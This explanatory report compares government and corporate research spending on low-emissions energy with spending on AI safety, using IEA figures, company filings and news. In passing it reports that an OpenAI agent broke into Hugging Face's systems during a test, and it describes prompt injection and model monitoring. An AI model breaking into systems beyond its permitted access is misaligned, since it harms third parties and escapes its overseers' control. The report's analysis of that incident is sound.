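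According to the IEA, companies spent just over $160 billion on energy research in 2024, almost three times as much as governments did. Venture capital investors put another $27 billion into energy start-ups in 2025.

| Source of money | $ billion | Share without venture capital | Share with venture capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 55 | 26% | 23% |
| Companies | 160 | 74% | 66% |
| Venture capital | 27 | – | 11% |

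Venture capital came to about $30 billion in 2024. Including it would barely change the shares, though the years don't quite match. It is less clear how much of this money pays for research, since a start-up can spend it on experiments or on its first factory and a sales team. When the IEA calculates energy's share of all the world's research, it uses only early-stage venture funding to estimate start-ups' research spending. On that logic, the public share is between 23% and 26%.

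About half of the corporate money comes from companies that supply energy or build energy infrastructure, such as oil producers, grid operators and wind turbine makers. The other half comes from industries that use energy, and nearly all of that comes from the car industry, which spends $85 billion. This one industry strongly affects the public share, which would rise to 42% without it. That figure overstates the role of governments, since they also fund research on car batteries and efficient engines.

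Corporate research budgets tend to follow sales, because many companies spend a stable share of their revenue on research. The car industry's spending on energy research grew by 9% a year between 2020 and 2023, then by less than 2% in 2024, when revenues were weaker. Chinese companies account for 60% of corporate research spending in energy supply and infrastructure, after tripling their spending in ten years. Total spending by companies elsewhere has hardly grown.

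Venture capital is far less steady. Energy start-ups raised less money in each of the past three years, while AI start-ups' share of all venture capital rose to around 30%. The IEA thinks governments may need to step in temporarily where private investors have left energy for AI.

### How the IEA estimates corporate research

Companies usually report how much they spent on research in their annual accounts, but not what the research was about. The IEA collects the totals from more than 3,000 companies and splits each total in proportion to the revenue from each of the company's businesses. If a manufacturer earns 30% of its revenue from wind turbines and 70% from trains, the IEA normally assigns 30% of the manufacturer's research spending to wind. Interviews and annual reports sometimes provide better information. The method probably understates spending on products a company does not sell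 yet, since these bring in no revenue.

Revenue can't show how much of a car company's research is about energy, because its research on engines and its research on seats both go into the same product. The IEA instead assumes that two-fifths of the industry's research is about energy, based on interviews and patent filings. The $85 billion therefore implies that car companies spent about $210 billion on all research. If the true fraction were a third, their energy research would be $71 billion, and if it were half, $106 billion. The public share of the total (without venture capital) would be 27% in the first case and 23% in the second.

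Volkswagen alone spent an average of $23 billion a year on research from 2022 to 2024. Two-fifths of that, about $9 billion, is roughly what the US government spends on energy research each year.

The IEA's corporate total is too low because it leaves out companies that are not listed on a stock exchange. It also leaves out most energy research by companies that make chemicals, steel, appliances or buildings, because the IEA's method can't separate that research from their other work. On the other hand, company accounts include a lot of routine product development that a public research agency would be unlikely to fund.

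### Why the IEA warns against adding the figures together

Chinese state-owned companies may appear in both the public and the corporate totals, because the IEA draws on their annual reports for each. The possible overlap runs to billions of dollars. Five Chinese state-controlled companies on the IEA's list of major research spenders averaged about $8.8 billion a year between them from 2022 to 2024:

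| Company | Research spending, $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| PetroChina | 2.9 |
| State Grid | 2.8 |
| Sinopec | 1.7 |
| China National Nuclear Corporation | 1.2 |
| China Three Gorges | 0.2 |

If all of this were counted in both totals, the public share would be 22% after removing it from the public total, or 27% after removing it from the corporate total. France avoids double counting by leaving state-owned companies out of its submission, so the $700 million a year that the electricity company EDF spends counts only as corporate research.

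The IEA's more basic objection to the sum is that companies and governments pay for different kinds of research. Companies spend most of their research money on fixing and improving products they already sell. Governments and venture capital investors fund more of the work that is likely to fail but could create a new industry. So although governments provide 26% of the money, they probably fund a larger share of the research on technologies that nobody sells yet.

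The balance between private and public money also varies by region. In the United States, energy start-ups raised $13.9 billion of venture capital in 2025, more than the federal government's energy research budget. In China they raised $1.9 billion, a small fraction of public spending on energy research.

### What AI companies disclose

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion (Franzen, 2026: *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*), and it spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure over the same period (EconoTimes, 2026: *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). These figures don't show how much it spent on safety.

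Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost about $49 million a day, so the annual budget of Britain's AISI would cover less than two days. If Anthropic devoted 1% of that spending to safety research, it would spend about $180 million a year on it, well above the highest estimate for alignment research by all governments, $114 million. However, much of the computing serves customers, and the actual percentage for safety could be higher or lower than 1%.

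American accounting rules require companies to report their total research spending, but not to break it down by subject. The IEA has the same problem with energy companies. Allocating research spending in proportion to revenue would not work for AI safety, because safety is not a product with its own sales. Interviews with the companies might produce a rough fraction like the one for cars, if the companies agreed on what to count.

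OpenAI has announced several funding commitments, but only its £5.6 million for the Alignment Project clearly funds alignment research. In September 2026 it committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, starting with operators of essential services in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The commitment covers AI tools, training and technical help. Like Britain's National Cyber Shield, it falls outside even the broad count. OpenAI may also provide some of it as its own products, as with the credits for Britain's biosecurity laboratory.

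Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models adds about 20% to computing requirements. This is a running cost, closer to deployment than to research, but it could be one of the largest safety expenses at any company. A company with Anthropic's computing bill would spend around $350 million a year on monitoring if it monitored a tenth of its work at that overhead.

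### What happened to OpenAI's 20% pledge

The 20% for monitoring is unrelated to a better-known 20% from July 2023, when OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said the company never came close to delivering that much. They said managers repeatedly rejected the team's requests for more chips, even though it was using far less computing power than promised. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned, and the company disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

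The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the computing at the end. On any reading, it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 5% of the total after two years and 1.25% after four. Multiplying OpenAI's later computing costs by 20% would therefore greatly overestimate its safety spending, even if the company had kept its word.

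In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas, according to one of the sources. By August 2024 around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). The pledge and the staffing from that period don't show what OpenAI spends now.

### Estimating company spending from the number of researchers

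No independent organisation seems to publish a regular estimate of what AI companies spend on safety. The most practical way for an outsider to estimate it is to multiply the number of researchers by the cost of each. The table below compares the estimates of public spending on alignment research with a company estimate based on two assumptions: that companies employ 300 to 600 of the roughly 1,100 full-time researchers in the count cited by 80,000 Hours, and that each costs $0.5 million to $1.5 million, including computing.

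| | Smallest company share | Largest company share |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at companies | 300 | 600 |
| Cost of each | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Company spending | $150 million | $900 million |
| Public alignment research | $114 million | $24 million |
| Public share of the two | 43% | 3% |

The numbers of company researchers and their costs are assumptions, and the cost of computing is the least certain. An experiment that retrains a leading model can cost far more than the researcher's salary, so the total could exceed $900 million. The number of researchers also depends on who counts as one, since an engineer who stops a chatbot from inventing facts might be a safety researcher at one company and a product engineer at another.

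Philanthropic grants come on top, at up to about $0.9 billion a year if Todd's upper estimate for grants and governments combined is right.

Governments fund about 26% of energy research, which is within the estimated range for AI safety research. So there is no good basis for saying that governments fund a smaller share of AI safety research than of energy research, although they spend far less money on it. One audited figure for safety research spending from each of the three or four largest developers would narrow the range more than any refinement of the public estimates.

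### What companies have a reason to fund

Companies underinvest in research when others get much of the benefit. A company that spends ten years on a new battery material can patent some of what it learns, but rivals will read the patents, hire its staff and take its products apart. The IEA lists further obstacles, including the long wait for revenue and poor information about what researchers elsewhere have achieved. Energy research faces another obstacle because the benefit of lower emissions goes to everyone, not just the customer who pays for the equipment.

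Geothermal energy fits the standard case for public research money well. Private investors avoided new ways of reaching underground heat because the projects were slow and risky, so governments funded nearly all the early work from the 1970s to the 2010s. Private investors put money in only once the technology looked close to making a profit.

Some AI safety research pays for itself. Businesses won't give an AI agent access to their email if a stranger can take control of the agent by hiding instructions in a message, an attack known as prompt injection. In a profile of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Fortune wrote that "safety leads to sales" and linked the company's alignment and interpretability research to business customers' concerns. Legal risk gives companies another reason to fund this research. According to Franzen, Anthropic warned investors that autonomous AI systems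 could expose it to liabilities that its insurance might not cover.

These incentives weaken as the possible harm gets larger and more remote. Customers notice an agent that deletes their files, but they can't tell whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested. A company can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage its model does. It also has little commercial reason to pay for research that would most likely result in a delay. In 2024, OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of its GPT-4o model before launch, according to Fortune's sources. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

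Companies' more recent behaviour is mixed. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training of advanced models after one of its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. There were also early signs that its next model might reach the highest level of cyberattack ability in its safety policy. OpenAI promised more alignment research and tighter security and monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. So a company will sometimes accept delay, at least after a public failure. According to Constantin, Anthropic saw no need to pause.

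Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal structure meant to reduce the pressure to make a profit. Its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This structure lets them fund safety research that will never earn money, but it doesn't require them to spend any particular amount. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

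That position makes sense for a single company, which would lose customers if it slowed down alone. It is also close to the textbook reason for public action. Public money can pay for research that the pressure to release models quickly discourages, though it can't remove the pressure itself. Such research includes methods that help every developer equally and tests whose results might embarrass the company that made the model.

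### Is company safety research independent?

Whether to count company research depends on what the total is for. A measure of how neglected AI safety is should include company research, because a good alignment paper is equally useful whoever paid the researcher. Leaving companies out makes the field look more neglected than it is. The IEA likewise counts Volkswagen's research as energy research without asking whether it is independent.

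Independence matters much more when the research concerns a product's safety. A buyer can measure whether a battery holds its charge, but an outsider has no such simple test of whether an AI model would deceive its users, and has to rely heavily on people with access to the model, the computing power and the results. Company researchers have the best access, but their employer decides which questions they study, whether they publish and how much computing they get, and OpenAI withdrew all of its Superalignment team's resources in one decision.

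Limits on what employees can say are part of the same problem. Kahn reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they publicly criticised the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had not known about the clause, that the company had never enforced it, and that it was changing the paperwork.

OpenAI has since tried something between internal research and outside inspection. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work on its premises to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and the publication of results. This is a clear improvement on relying on the company's own staff, though OpenAI still chooses which organisations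 to let in.

Public funding doesn't guarantee independence either. AI companies don't pay AISI's staff, but the staff need those companies' goodwill to test unreleased models.

### Does public money replace private money or attract it?

Public research money can lead companies to spend more of their own, which economists call crowding in, or less, which they call crowding out. If a government gives a company €1 million for research and the company adds €850,000 that it would not otherwise have spent, total research spending rises by €1.85 million. If the company instead cuts its own research budget by €1 million, total spending stays the same.

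The figure of 85 cents per euro comes from evaluations of EU research programmes, which cover all subjects and not just energy. The IEA presents it as an average for these programmes, but its more detailed figures show that it applies only to the programme for 2007 to 2013. Estimates for the later ones are much lower:

| EU programme | Extra money attracted per euro |
|---|---|
| Seventh Framework Programme, 2007–2013 | €0.85 from the private sector |
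| Horizon 2020, 2014–2020 | €0.15 for applied research, nothing for basic research |
| Horizon Europe, 2021–2027 (interim) | €0.15 to €0.35 for applied research, nothing for basic research |

The drop may partly reflect different methods, so it doesn't prove that EU money has become worse at attracting partners. The gap between applied and basic research is more informative. Companies add money when they expect the research to lead to a product. The zero result for basic research means that public money neither attracts nor displaces private money, as one would expect if companies had no plans to do the work themselves.

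Tax breaks for research have a longer record, although no country offers one for energy alone. Studies in rich countries find that companies typically raise their research spending by about as much as the government gives up in tax. If a $1 tax credit leads to $1 of extra research, the government has in effect paid for all of it. Companies add money of their own only when the ratio is above one, so the IEA overstates the effect when it describes a one-to-one response as attracting private capital. Grants and tax breaks seem to have similar effects on company spending, and both work best for small companies.

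Energy grants usually require companies to pay part of the cost, but this doesn't guarantee extra funding, because a company may bring a project it would have carried out anyway. To measure how much funding the grants add, an evaluator needs a comparison group, such as companies that applied for a grant and just missed out. The IEA calls this approach underused.

There is even less evidence for AI safety. OpenAI contributed at least 26 pence to the Alignment Project for each pound of public money. If only half of the project's total were public, private partners would have added a pound for each public pound. Either figure compares well with the recent EU results, particularly for a programme that funds so much theory. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have spent the £5.6 million on alignment anyway, perhaps on its own staff.

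Public spending could crowd out company spending on testing, because a company that expects AISI to examine its next model for cyberattack abilities might do less of that testing itself. The amounts are small, since the largest estimate of public alignment spending is less than Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in three days. Competition for people is a bigger concern. The field is so small that a new public programme that hires experienced staff may take them from a company or a nonprofit, and push up salaries for everyone. Grants like the Alignment Project's, which bring in mathematicians, economists and physicists from outside the field, are less likely to have this effect.

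## How large is the gap on matching definitions?

Governments spend between 380 and 1,800 times as much on low-emissions energy research as on alignment research. If AI safety also includes AI safety institutes, AI security and trustworthy-AI programmes, the ratio falls to between about 90 and 310. The ranges are wide mostly because nobody knows how much governments spend on AI safety. In Britain, which keeps the best records, energy research gets about 24 times as much as AISI.

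### The two AI safety totals

The narrow count of public funding for alignment research is $24 million to $114 million a year. The broad count is slightly harder to calculate because the institutes' budgets include some of the alignment money.

| $ million per year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Five safety institutes with known budgets | 122 | 189 |
| ARIA's programmes | 15 | 45 |
| Alignment research by other governments | 0 | 57 |
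| Trustworthy AI, Britain | 0 | 89 |
| Trustworthy AI and AI security, other governments | 0 | 89 |
| Broad count | 137 | 469 |

The low column contains only programmes with a published budget. The high column spreads AISI's extra £120 million over four years and doubles the budgets of the other four institutes. It also includes nearly £50 million for ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme to help AI agents coordinate securely, spread over an assumed three years.

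The figure for trustworthy AI in Britain is a guess based on one published number. The research funder UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. Responsible and trustworthy AI is one of its six priority areas. An equal split would give each area £67 million a year, but UKRI has not published a split and the true share could be much smaller. The last row assumes that all other governments together spend as much as Britain, as the high estimate for alignment research does.

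All sterling amounts are converted at $1.34 to the pound, based on a Hürriyet Daily News report from October 2026 that gave £120 million as $161 million. The energy amounts are in 2024 dollars and would be perhaps 6% higher in 2026 prices, which is far too small a difference to matter for this comparison.

### Dividing one by the other

The IEA estimates public spending on energy research at $55 billion in 2025. Low-emissions research made up 78% of the total in 2024, and the same share in 2025 would be about $43 billion.

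Spending on demonstration is harder to exclude. The IEA asks governments to report it separately, but several don't, and there is no worldwide breakdown. The best substitute is an estimate in the IEA's *Promising new technologies face market uncertainty in pivotal moment* of around $60 billion in public and private funding for large demonstration projects this decade. That is $6 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years, and subtracting all of it leaves $37 billion.

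This subtraction is crude. It removes too much, because some of the $60 billion is private money that was never in the public total, but it also doesn't subtract spending on smaller pilot plants. The error can't change the ratio much, because demonstration would have to account for half of the $43 billion to halve it.

| Public energy research | $ billion | Divided by narrow count | Divided by broad count |
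|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 55 | 480 to 2,300 | 120 to 400 |
| Low-emissions only | 43 | 380 to 1,800 | 91 to 310 |
| Low-emissions, without large demonstration projects | 37 | 320 to 1,500 | 79 to 270 |

Adding climate science would push the ratios back up. Governments spend at least $10 billion a year on it by the wider count, which includes weather satellites and forecasting. Adding $10 billion would raise the $43 billion to $53 billion and increase each ratio in that row by about a quarter.

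The difference in which countries are counted matters more than the difference over demonstration spending. About $23 billion of the $55 billion comes from China and other countries outside the IEA, while the AI totals include almost nothing from those countries except Singapore's institute. China must spend something on AI safety, but it publishes no figure that could go into the table. A fairer comparison would use the $26.8 billion that GreentechLead reported for IEA members in 2024, plus the EU's own $5.3 billion. That sum, about $32 billion, is 280 to 1,300 times the same AI totals on the narrow count and 68 to 230 times on the broad one.

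Most of these ratios are larger than the 100 in Todd's chart. His $1 billion for AI includes private grants and is more than twice the high estimate for the broad count.

The comparison can also include private money on both sides. Governments and companies together spend about $215 billion a year on energy research, although the IEA warns that the two sums overlap and pay for different work. They spend between $174 million and $1 billion on alignment, if the assumptions about the number and cost of company researchers are right. Energy research therefore gets between 210 and 1,200 times as much. Adding another $0.9 billion of philanthropy to the alignment total, the most that Todd's estimate allows, would lower the bottom of that range to about 110. With private money included, the gap in research money is at least a hundredfold and probably several times that.

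### Wider measures of energy spending

Research is a small part of what the world spends on energy, so a different choice of energy total can produce almost any ratio.

| Energy or climate total, 2025 | $ billion | Multiple of public energy research | Divided by narrow count | Divided by broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All energy investment | 3,300 | 60 | 29,000 to 138,000 | 7,000 to 24,000 |
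| Total climate finance (preliminary) | 2,060 | 37 | 18,000 to 86,000 | 4,400 to 15,000 |
| Direct government energy spending | 405 | 7 | 3,600 to 17,000 | 860 to 3,000 |
| Public energy research | 55 | 1 | 480 to 2,300 | 120 to 400 |

None of the top three rows has a counterpart on the AI side. The nearest equivalent to installing solar panels would be what companies spend on running safeguards and monitoring their models, and there is no public total for that. The rows also can't be added together because they overlap. For example, spending on a subsidised electric car could appear in two or three of them.

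Energy investment is the least suitable of the three measures of effort on climate change, because much of it pays for fossil fuels. The IEA expects investment to reach $3.4 trillion in 2026, with about $1.2 trillion going to oil, gas and coal.

Climate finance matches the problem better but still mostly pays for deployment. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes et al., 2026) counts public and private investment that directly or indirectly helps cut emissions or adapt to climate change. The total passed $2 trillion for the first time in 2024. Households supplied $333 billion of it by buying things like electric cars, heat pumps and efficient appliances. Adaptation got only $64 billion.

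The $405 billion figure for direct government spending comes from the IEA and includes a good deal that few people would call climate policy. Public transport accounts for $82 billion, including spending on Britain's High Speed Two railway. In 2022 and 2023, between 20% and 30% of government energy spending went on temporary help with consumers' fuel and electricity bills, which does little to cut emissions because it shields people from high fossil fuel prices.

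Even estimates of government spending on climate and energy depend on the definition used. For 2024, the IEA puts direct government energy spending at $370 billion, while Abraham and colleagues trace only $140 billion of climate finance to government budgets. They count development banks and state-owned companies separately and include only new investment.

The total can also change after publication. Britain's allocation to the company that manages its contracts with low-carbon power producers was $56 billion for 2025, but according to the IEA's *Corrigendum* (2026), later estimates are 30% lower. The difference is about $17 billion, or at least 36 years of public AI safety spending at the highest rate estimated above.

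### Britain's budgets side by side

The comparison is cleaner in Britain, because DSIT funds both the Met Office and AISI and lists their planned funding for 2026/27 to 2029/30 in one table.

| £ million over four years | Met Office | AISI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published plan | 1,467 | 240 | 6.1 |
| With AISI's extra £120 million | 1,467 | 360 | 4.1 |
| Also without the Met Office's supercomputer payment | 1,343 | 360 | 3.7 |

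The second and third rows assume that all of the extra money falls within the four years, which HM Treasury has not confirmed.

Even a ratio of 4 overstates the difference in research, because much of the Met Office's budget pays for weather forecasts. DSIT doesn't break that budget down, but if, for illustration, a third of it went to climate science, the ratio would be 2.0 on the published plan and 1.4 with the extra money.

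The National Measurement System, another line in DSIT's table, may be a closer match for what AISI does. It maintains the country's standards for physical measurements and gets £558 million over the same period, 2.3 times AISI's published plan. Physical measurement is a mature science with laboratories to run, while AISI is still working out how to measure many of the things it studies.

These ratios are much smaller than the worldwide ones, partly because the Met Office is only one climate body. The IEA reports that Britain spent $2,085 million on energy research in 2024. That is 24 times AISI's 2025/26 budget of $88 million, and 37 to 87 times the $24 million to $57 million a year that goes to British alignment research alone.

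Most of the remaining difference arises because Britain accounts for about 4% of the world's public energy research spending but nearly three-quarters of the known budgets of AI safety institutes. The worldwide gap is so large because other governments spend very little on AI safety or don't disclose what they spend, and the available figures don't show which.

### Two programmes from one agency

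ARIA's climate cooling programme has £56.8 million, and its AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million. This is the only comparison here in which AI safety gets more.

The climate programme studies whether people could ever cool the planet deliberately and safely, for example by making clouds reflect more sunlight. It has 22 teams, according to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*. Five projects include small outdoor experiments. One is already pumping seawater onto Arctic ice in Canada, where it freezes and thickens the ice. Two will spray seawater to see whether it brightens clouds, one will put electric charge into fog, and one will expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere inside a sealed container. Other teams build computer models, observe natural processes such as volcanic emissions, or study how governments might control cooling technology. ARIA says the evidence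 could lead to a decision not to use the technology.

The two budgets are close mainly because ARIA's programmes tend to be similar in size, not because anyone judged climate and AI equally deserving. According to ARIA's *Reporting and policies*, its first seven programmes, along with some smaller seed grants, received more than £400 million, an average of about £57 million per programme.

The result also depends on what each side includes. Without the £20 million that Safeguarded AI now offers for secure software, which may not count as AI safety, the climate programme is about 1.5 times as large as the AI one. Adding Scaling Trust makes the AI side nearly twice as large as the climate side. But it would be unfair to add Scaling Trust without also adding ARIA's other climate work, which includes a programme to build long-lasting aircraft or other platforms for measuring the atmosphere.

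The pair does show how much the ratio depends on the breadth of the fields compared. Alignment and climate cooling are each one research agenda within a larger field. When ARIA awarded the first £45 million of the programme to 21 projects, Britain became the world's largest government funder of research on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, according to SRM360's *UK’s ARIA Announces £45m Funding for 21 “Climate Cooling” Research Projects*. A single climate topic can therefore have a budget about as small as alignment's, even though the budget for climate research as a whole is hundreds of times larger.

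ARIA spent £128.5 million on research in the year to March 2026, a quarter of the £514.1 million it had in active research agreements that month, according to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026). At the same pace, Safeguarded AI would spend about $20 million a year, which is within the $15 million to $23 million used in the narrow count.

### Other ways to scale the budgets

Dividing two budgets from the same country by its GDP doesn't change the ratio between them. Britain spends 0.057% of its GDP on energy research, still 24 times the roughly 0.0024% it spends on AISI.

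Share of GDP is more useful for comparing countries. IEA members have a combined GDP of roughly $64 trillion, estimated from their energy research budgets and the share of GDP these represent. If every member spent the same share of GDP on an AI safety institute as Britain does, the total would be about $1.5 billion a year, more than ten times what the five institutes with known budgets get today. The ratio of energy research budgets to AI safety budgets across all members would then fall to about 20.

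Energy gets about 5% of public research money in Europe, while AISI gets 0.4% of DSIT's research budget, a ratio of about 12. The true ratio is higher because other British departments also fund research, so AISI's share of all British public research money is below 0.4%.

UKRI's £1.6 billion for AI is about 4% of its total budget for the same four years. AI as a whole gets a share of British research money not far below energy's share in Europe. AI safety is a small part of that effort. UKRI plans to spend £6.70 on AI for every pound in AISI's published plan, or £4.40 once AISI's extra money is included. Both ratios are minimums, because the UK government says there is significant further AI spending elsewhere in UKRI's budget. Some of the £1.6 billion will also pay for safety work, so not all of it will go towards making AI more capable.

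The gap is wider when past spending is included. Public energy research came to about $450 billion from 2016 to 2025. This total is calculated from a starting level of about $29 billion, the IEA's growth rate of 10% a year up to 2023, and spending of $55 billion in each of 2024 and 2025.

Public AI safety spending has hardly had time to accumulate. By spring 2026 AISI had received roughly $220 million, if its initial £100 million covered its first two years. The other four institutes had received perhaps $80 million, and Safeguarded AI had spent around $40 million. The total is about $340 million, which gives a cumulative ratio of 1,300. The annual ratio, also counting only programmes with known budgets, is about 400.

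There is a decent case for using the accumulated figure in the neglectedness argument, because Cotton-Barratt's model, in which researchers solve the easy problems first, depends on all the resources a field has ever had, not on one year's budget. But old research loses value. A reactor study from the 1970s may be of little use to someone designing a battery now, and some alignment research on the models of 2023 may already be out of date.

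The accumulated ratio will also fall quickly. If both fields kept spending at today's rate, it would drop to about 740 by 2030, because four more years would more than double the AI safety total but raise the energy total by only half.

### Which inputs matter most

The table shows how far each choice moves the ratio when everything else stays the same.

| Change | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|
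| All energy investment in place of public energy research | 60 times as high |
| Climate finance in place of public energy research | 37 times as high |
| Direct government energy spending in place of public energy research | 7 times as high |
| Narrow count in place of broad count | 4 to 6 times as high |
| Low estimate in place of high estimate, narrow count | 5 times as high |
| Low estimate in place of high estimate, broad count | 3 times as high |
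| Ten-year total in place of one year | 3 times as high |
| IEA members and the EU in place of the world | 42% lower |
| Low-emissions research only | 22% lower |
| Removing large demonstration projects | 14% lower |
| A pound worth 10% more | At most 9% lower |

The choice of energy total affects the ratio most, and better data can't settle that choice because it is a matter of definition. Once the comparison uses research budgets, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is in the AI figures. If a government turned out to be spending an unreported $500 million a year on trustworthy AI, the ratio of all energy research to the low broad count would drop from about 400 to 86. Adding $500 million to energy research instead would raise the ratio by less than 1%.

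The table leaves out only the motive for energy research, because nobody has measured it. Governments fund much of this research for energy security or to help their industries. If they spent only a fifth of the $43 billion because of climate change, the ratio would range from 75 to 360 on the narrow count and from 18 to 63 on the broad one. Counting spending strictly by motive would also shrink the AI totals, since governments fund trustworthy AI partly to encourage businesses to use it.

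## Are research budgets a fairer basis than total finance flows?

Research budgets are the fairer basis for judging how governments treat the two fields, or what another research dollar might achieve. They are a bad measure of how much the world is doing about climate change, because most of that work is now deployment.

### The case for research budgets

Research budgets pay for new knowledge in both fields, whereas total climate finance mostly pays for other things. The $2 trillion figure mainly covers the deployment of climate solutions, plus some training and policy work, according to Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025). The total for energy investment counts capital spending on assets such as power stations and excludes research, maintenance and financing costs, according to the IEA's *Tracking energy investment*, so dividing it by an AI safety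 research budget would compare construction with research.

Research budgets also leave out investment that people make for profit. About $665 billion a year goes into renewable power projects, $365 billion of it into solar, according to Down To Earth's *Clean energy investment saved fuel importers $260 billion in 2025*. Many of the investors expect to sell the electricity for more than it costs to produce. Others depend on subsidies, and nobody has a good way to separate their share from ordinary business investment.

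India's *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*, a submission to a UN committee, breaks down the $2 trillion. About 85% of the money stayed in the country that raised it, and China's domestic finance alone came to $731 billion. Only $58.7 billion, less than 3%, went from advanced economies to developing ones as grants or on other concessional terms. The total also counts commitments, so some of the money may never reach a project. India was worried that people would mistake the total for aid from rich countries, but the breakdown also shows that little of the money resembles a donation or a research grant.

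Another problem with finance totals is that they can fall when technology improves. If solar panels halve in price and the world installs the same number, spending on panels halves but the panels cut emissions by the same amount as before. Climate Policy Initiative (2026) estimates that growth in climate finance slowed from 30% in 2021 to 6% in 2024 and 2–3% in 2025, and gives lower technology costs as one possible reason.

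Finally, AI safety has little to deploy at scale. A government that wanted to spend an extra $100 billion on cutting emissions could buy solar panels, heat pumps and power lines. There is no equivalent purchase for alignment, because nobody has a method that reliably aligns systems more capable than people. This argument is weaker than it was a few years ago, because AI companies now run safeguards and monitoring on a large scale.

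### The case against, and some replies

Research budgets understate the total climate effort by too much to serve as a measure of it. About $2.2 trillion of the world's energy investment in 2026 will go to grids, storage, nuclear power, renewables and other clean options, according to the IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans*. That is 40 times what governments spend on energy research.

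Total finance matters less for the value of another research dollar, because building a wind farm doesn't use up research ideas. Building more can also make those ideas more valuable. A discovery that cut the cost of solar projects by 1% would save about $3.7 billion a year at today's level of investment. If the world built a tenth as much solar power, the same discovery would save a tenth as much.

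Governments fund much energy research for security or industry, but a cheaper battery replaces petrol whatever the reason for funding it, so this research should be given some weight. In 80,000 Hours' example of ageing, few researchers set out to prevent its causes, and most of the progress probably comes from general biomedical research. 80,000 Hours accounts for such indirect work in its framework's solvability score.

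The motive for funding energy affects which technologies get the money. The IEA notes that countries worried about imports are turning to domestic energy of every kind, including coal in some cases. Counting only low-emissions research mostly solves this problem. The same rule must then apply to AI, which means counting the safety research that companies do because customers want reliable products.

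Funding a demonstration plant is more like paying for construction than funding alignment research. In 2025, the US government awarded $800 million for small nuclear reactors to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power utility, and the developer Holtec, according to the IEA. Much of that money will go toward concrete, steel and machinery. The award is seven times the highest estimate of governments' total annual spending on alignment research, though it will probably be spent over several years.

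Some demonstration projects are real experiments. Mazama Energy, an American start-up, received $20 million from the US government for a pilot geothermal plant in volcanic rock at 331°C, a temperature that developers had considered too risky. A $32 million plant in Namibia makes iron with hydrogen instead of coal. It will produce 15,000 tonnes a year at first, and its German owners hope to reach 200,000. Plants like these show whether a process works outside the laboratory, which no cheaper test could establish. Even removing all the large demonstration projects lowers the funding ratio by only 14%.

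Public budgets exclude research by companies. Many comparisons still use public money alone, because there is a reasonable estimate of company research spending for energy but only a guess for AI safety.

Lizka's *ITN 201*, an essay on common mistakes in ranking problems, warns against comparing one "slice" of the spending on each problem when the slices make up different shares of their totals. Leaving philanthropy aside, governments pay for about a quarter of energy research and between 3% and 43% of alignment research. If the alignment share is 3%, comparing public budgets exaggerates the gap in total research money about ninefold. If it is 43%, the comparison understates the gap by about 40%. The essay also warns against using slices from a country that is unusual for one of the problems, or from years when spending is changing fast. Both concerns apply here, because of Britain's share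 of AI safety spending and the field's rapid growth.

### What would deployment mean in AI safety?

A total for AI safety that matched climate finance would include the cost of keeping AI systems safe in everyday use. This spending falls roughly into four kinds:

| Spending | What companies pay for | Nearest climate equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Systems that check what an AI model is doing | Drones that detect methane leaks |
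| Safeguards | Filters and extra training that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests | Equipment that captures carbon dioxide from a chimney |
| Security | Protection against people who steal or tamper with models | None that is close |
| Compliance | Tests, audits and incident reports that the law requires | Measuring and reporting emissions |

Nobody publishes a total for these, but a rough calculation shows how large they could be. At the 20% overhead of OpenAI's monitoring system, a company with Anthropic's computing bill would pay about $0.36 billion a year to monitor a tenth of its work, or $3.6 billion to monitor all of it. If the whole industry spent five times as much as that company, a figure chosen only for illustration, monitoring would cost $1.8 billion to $18 billion a year. Total climate finance would then be about 110 to 1,100 times as large.

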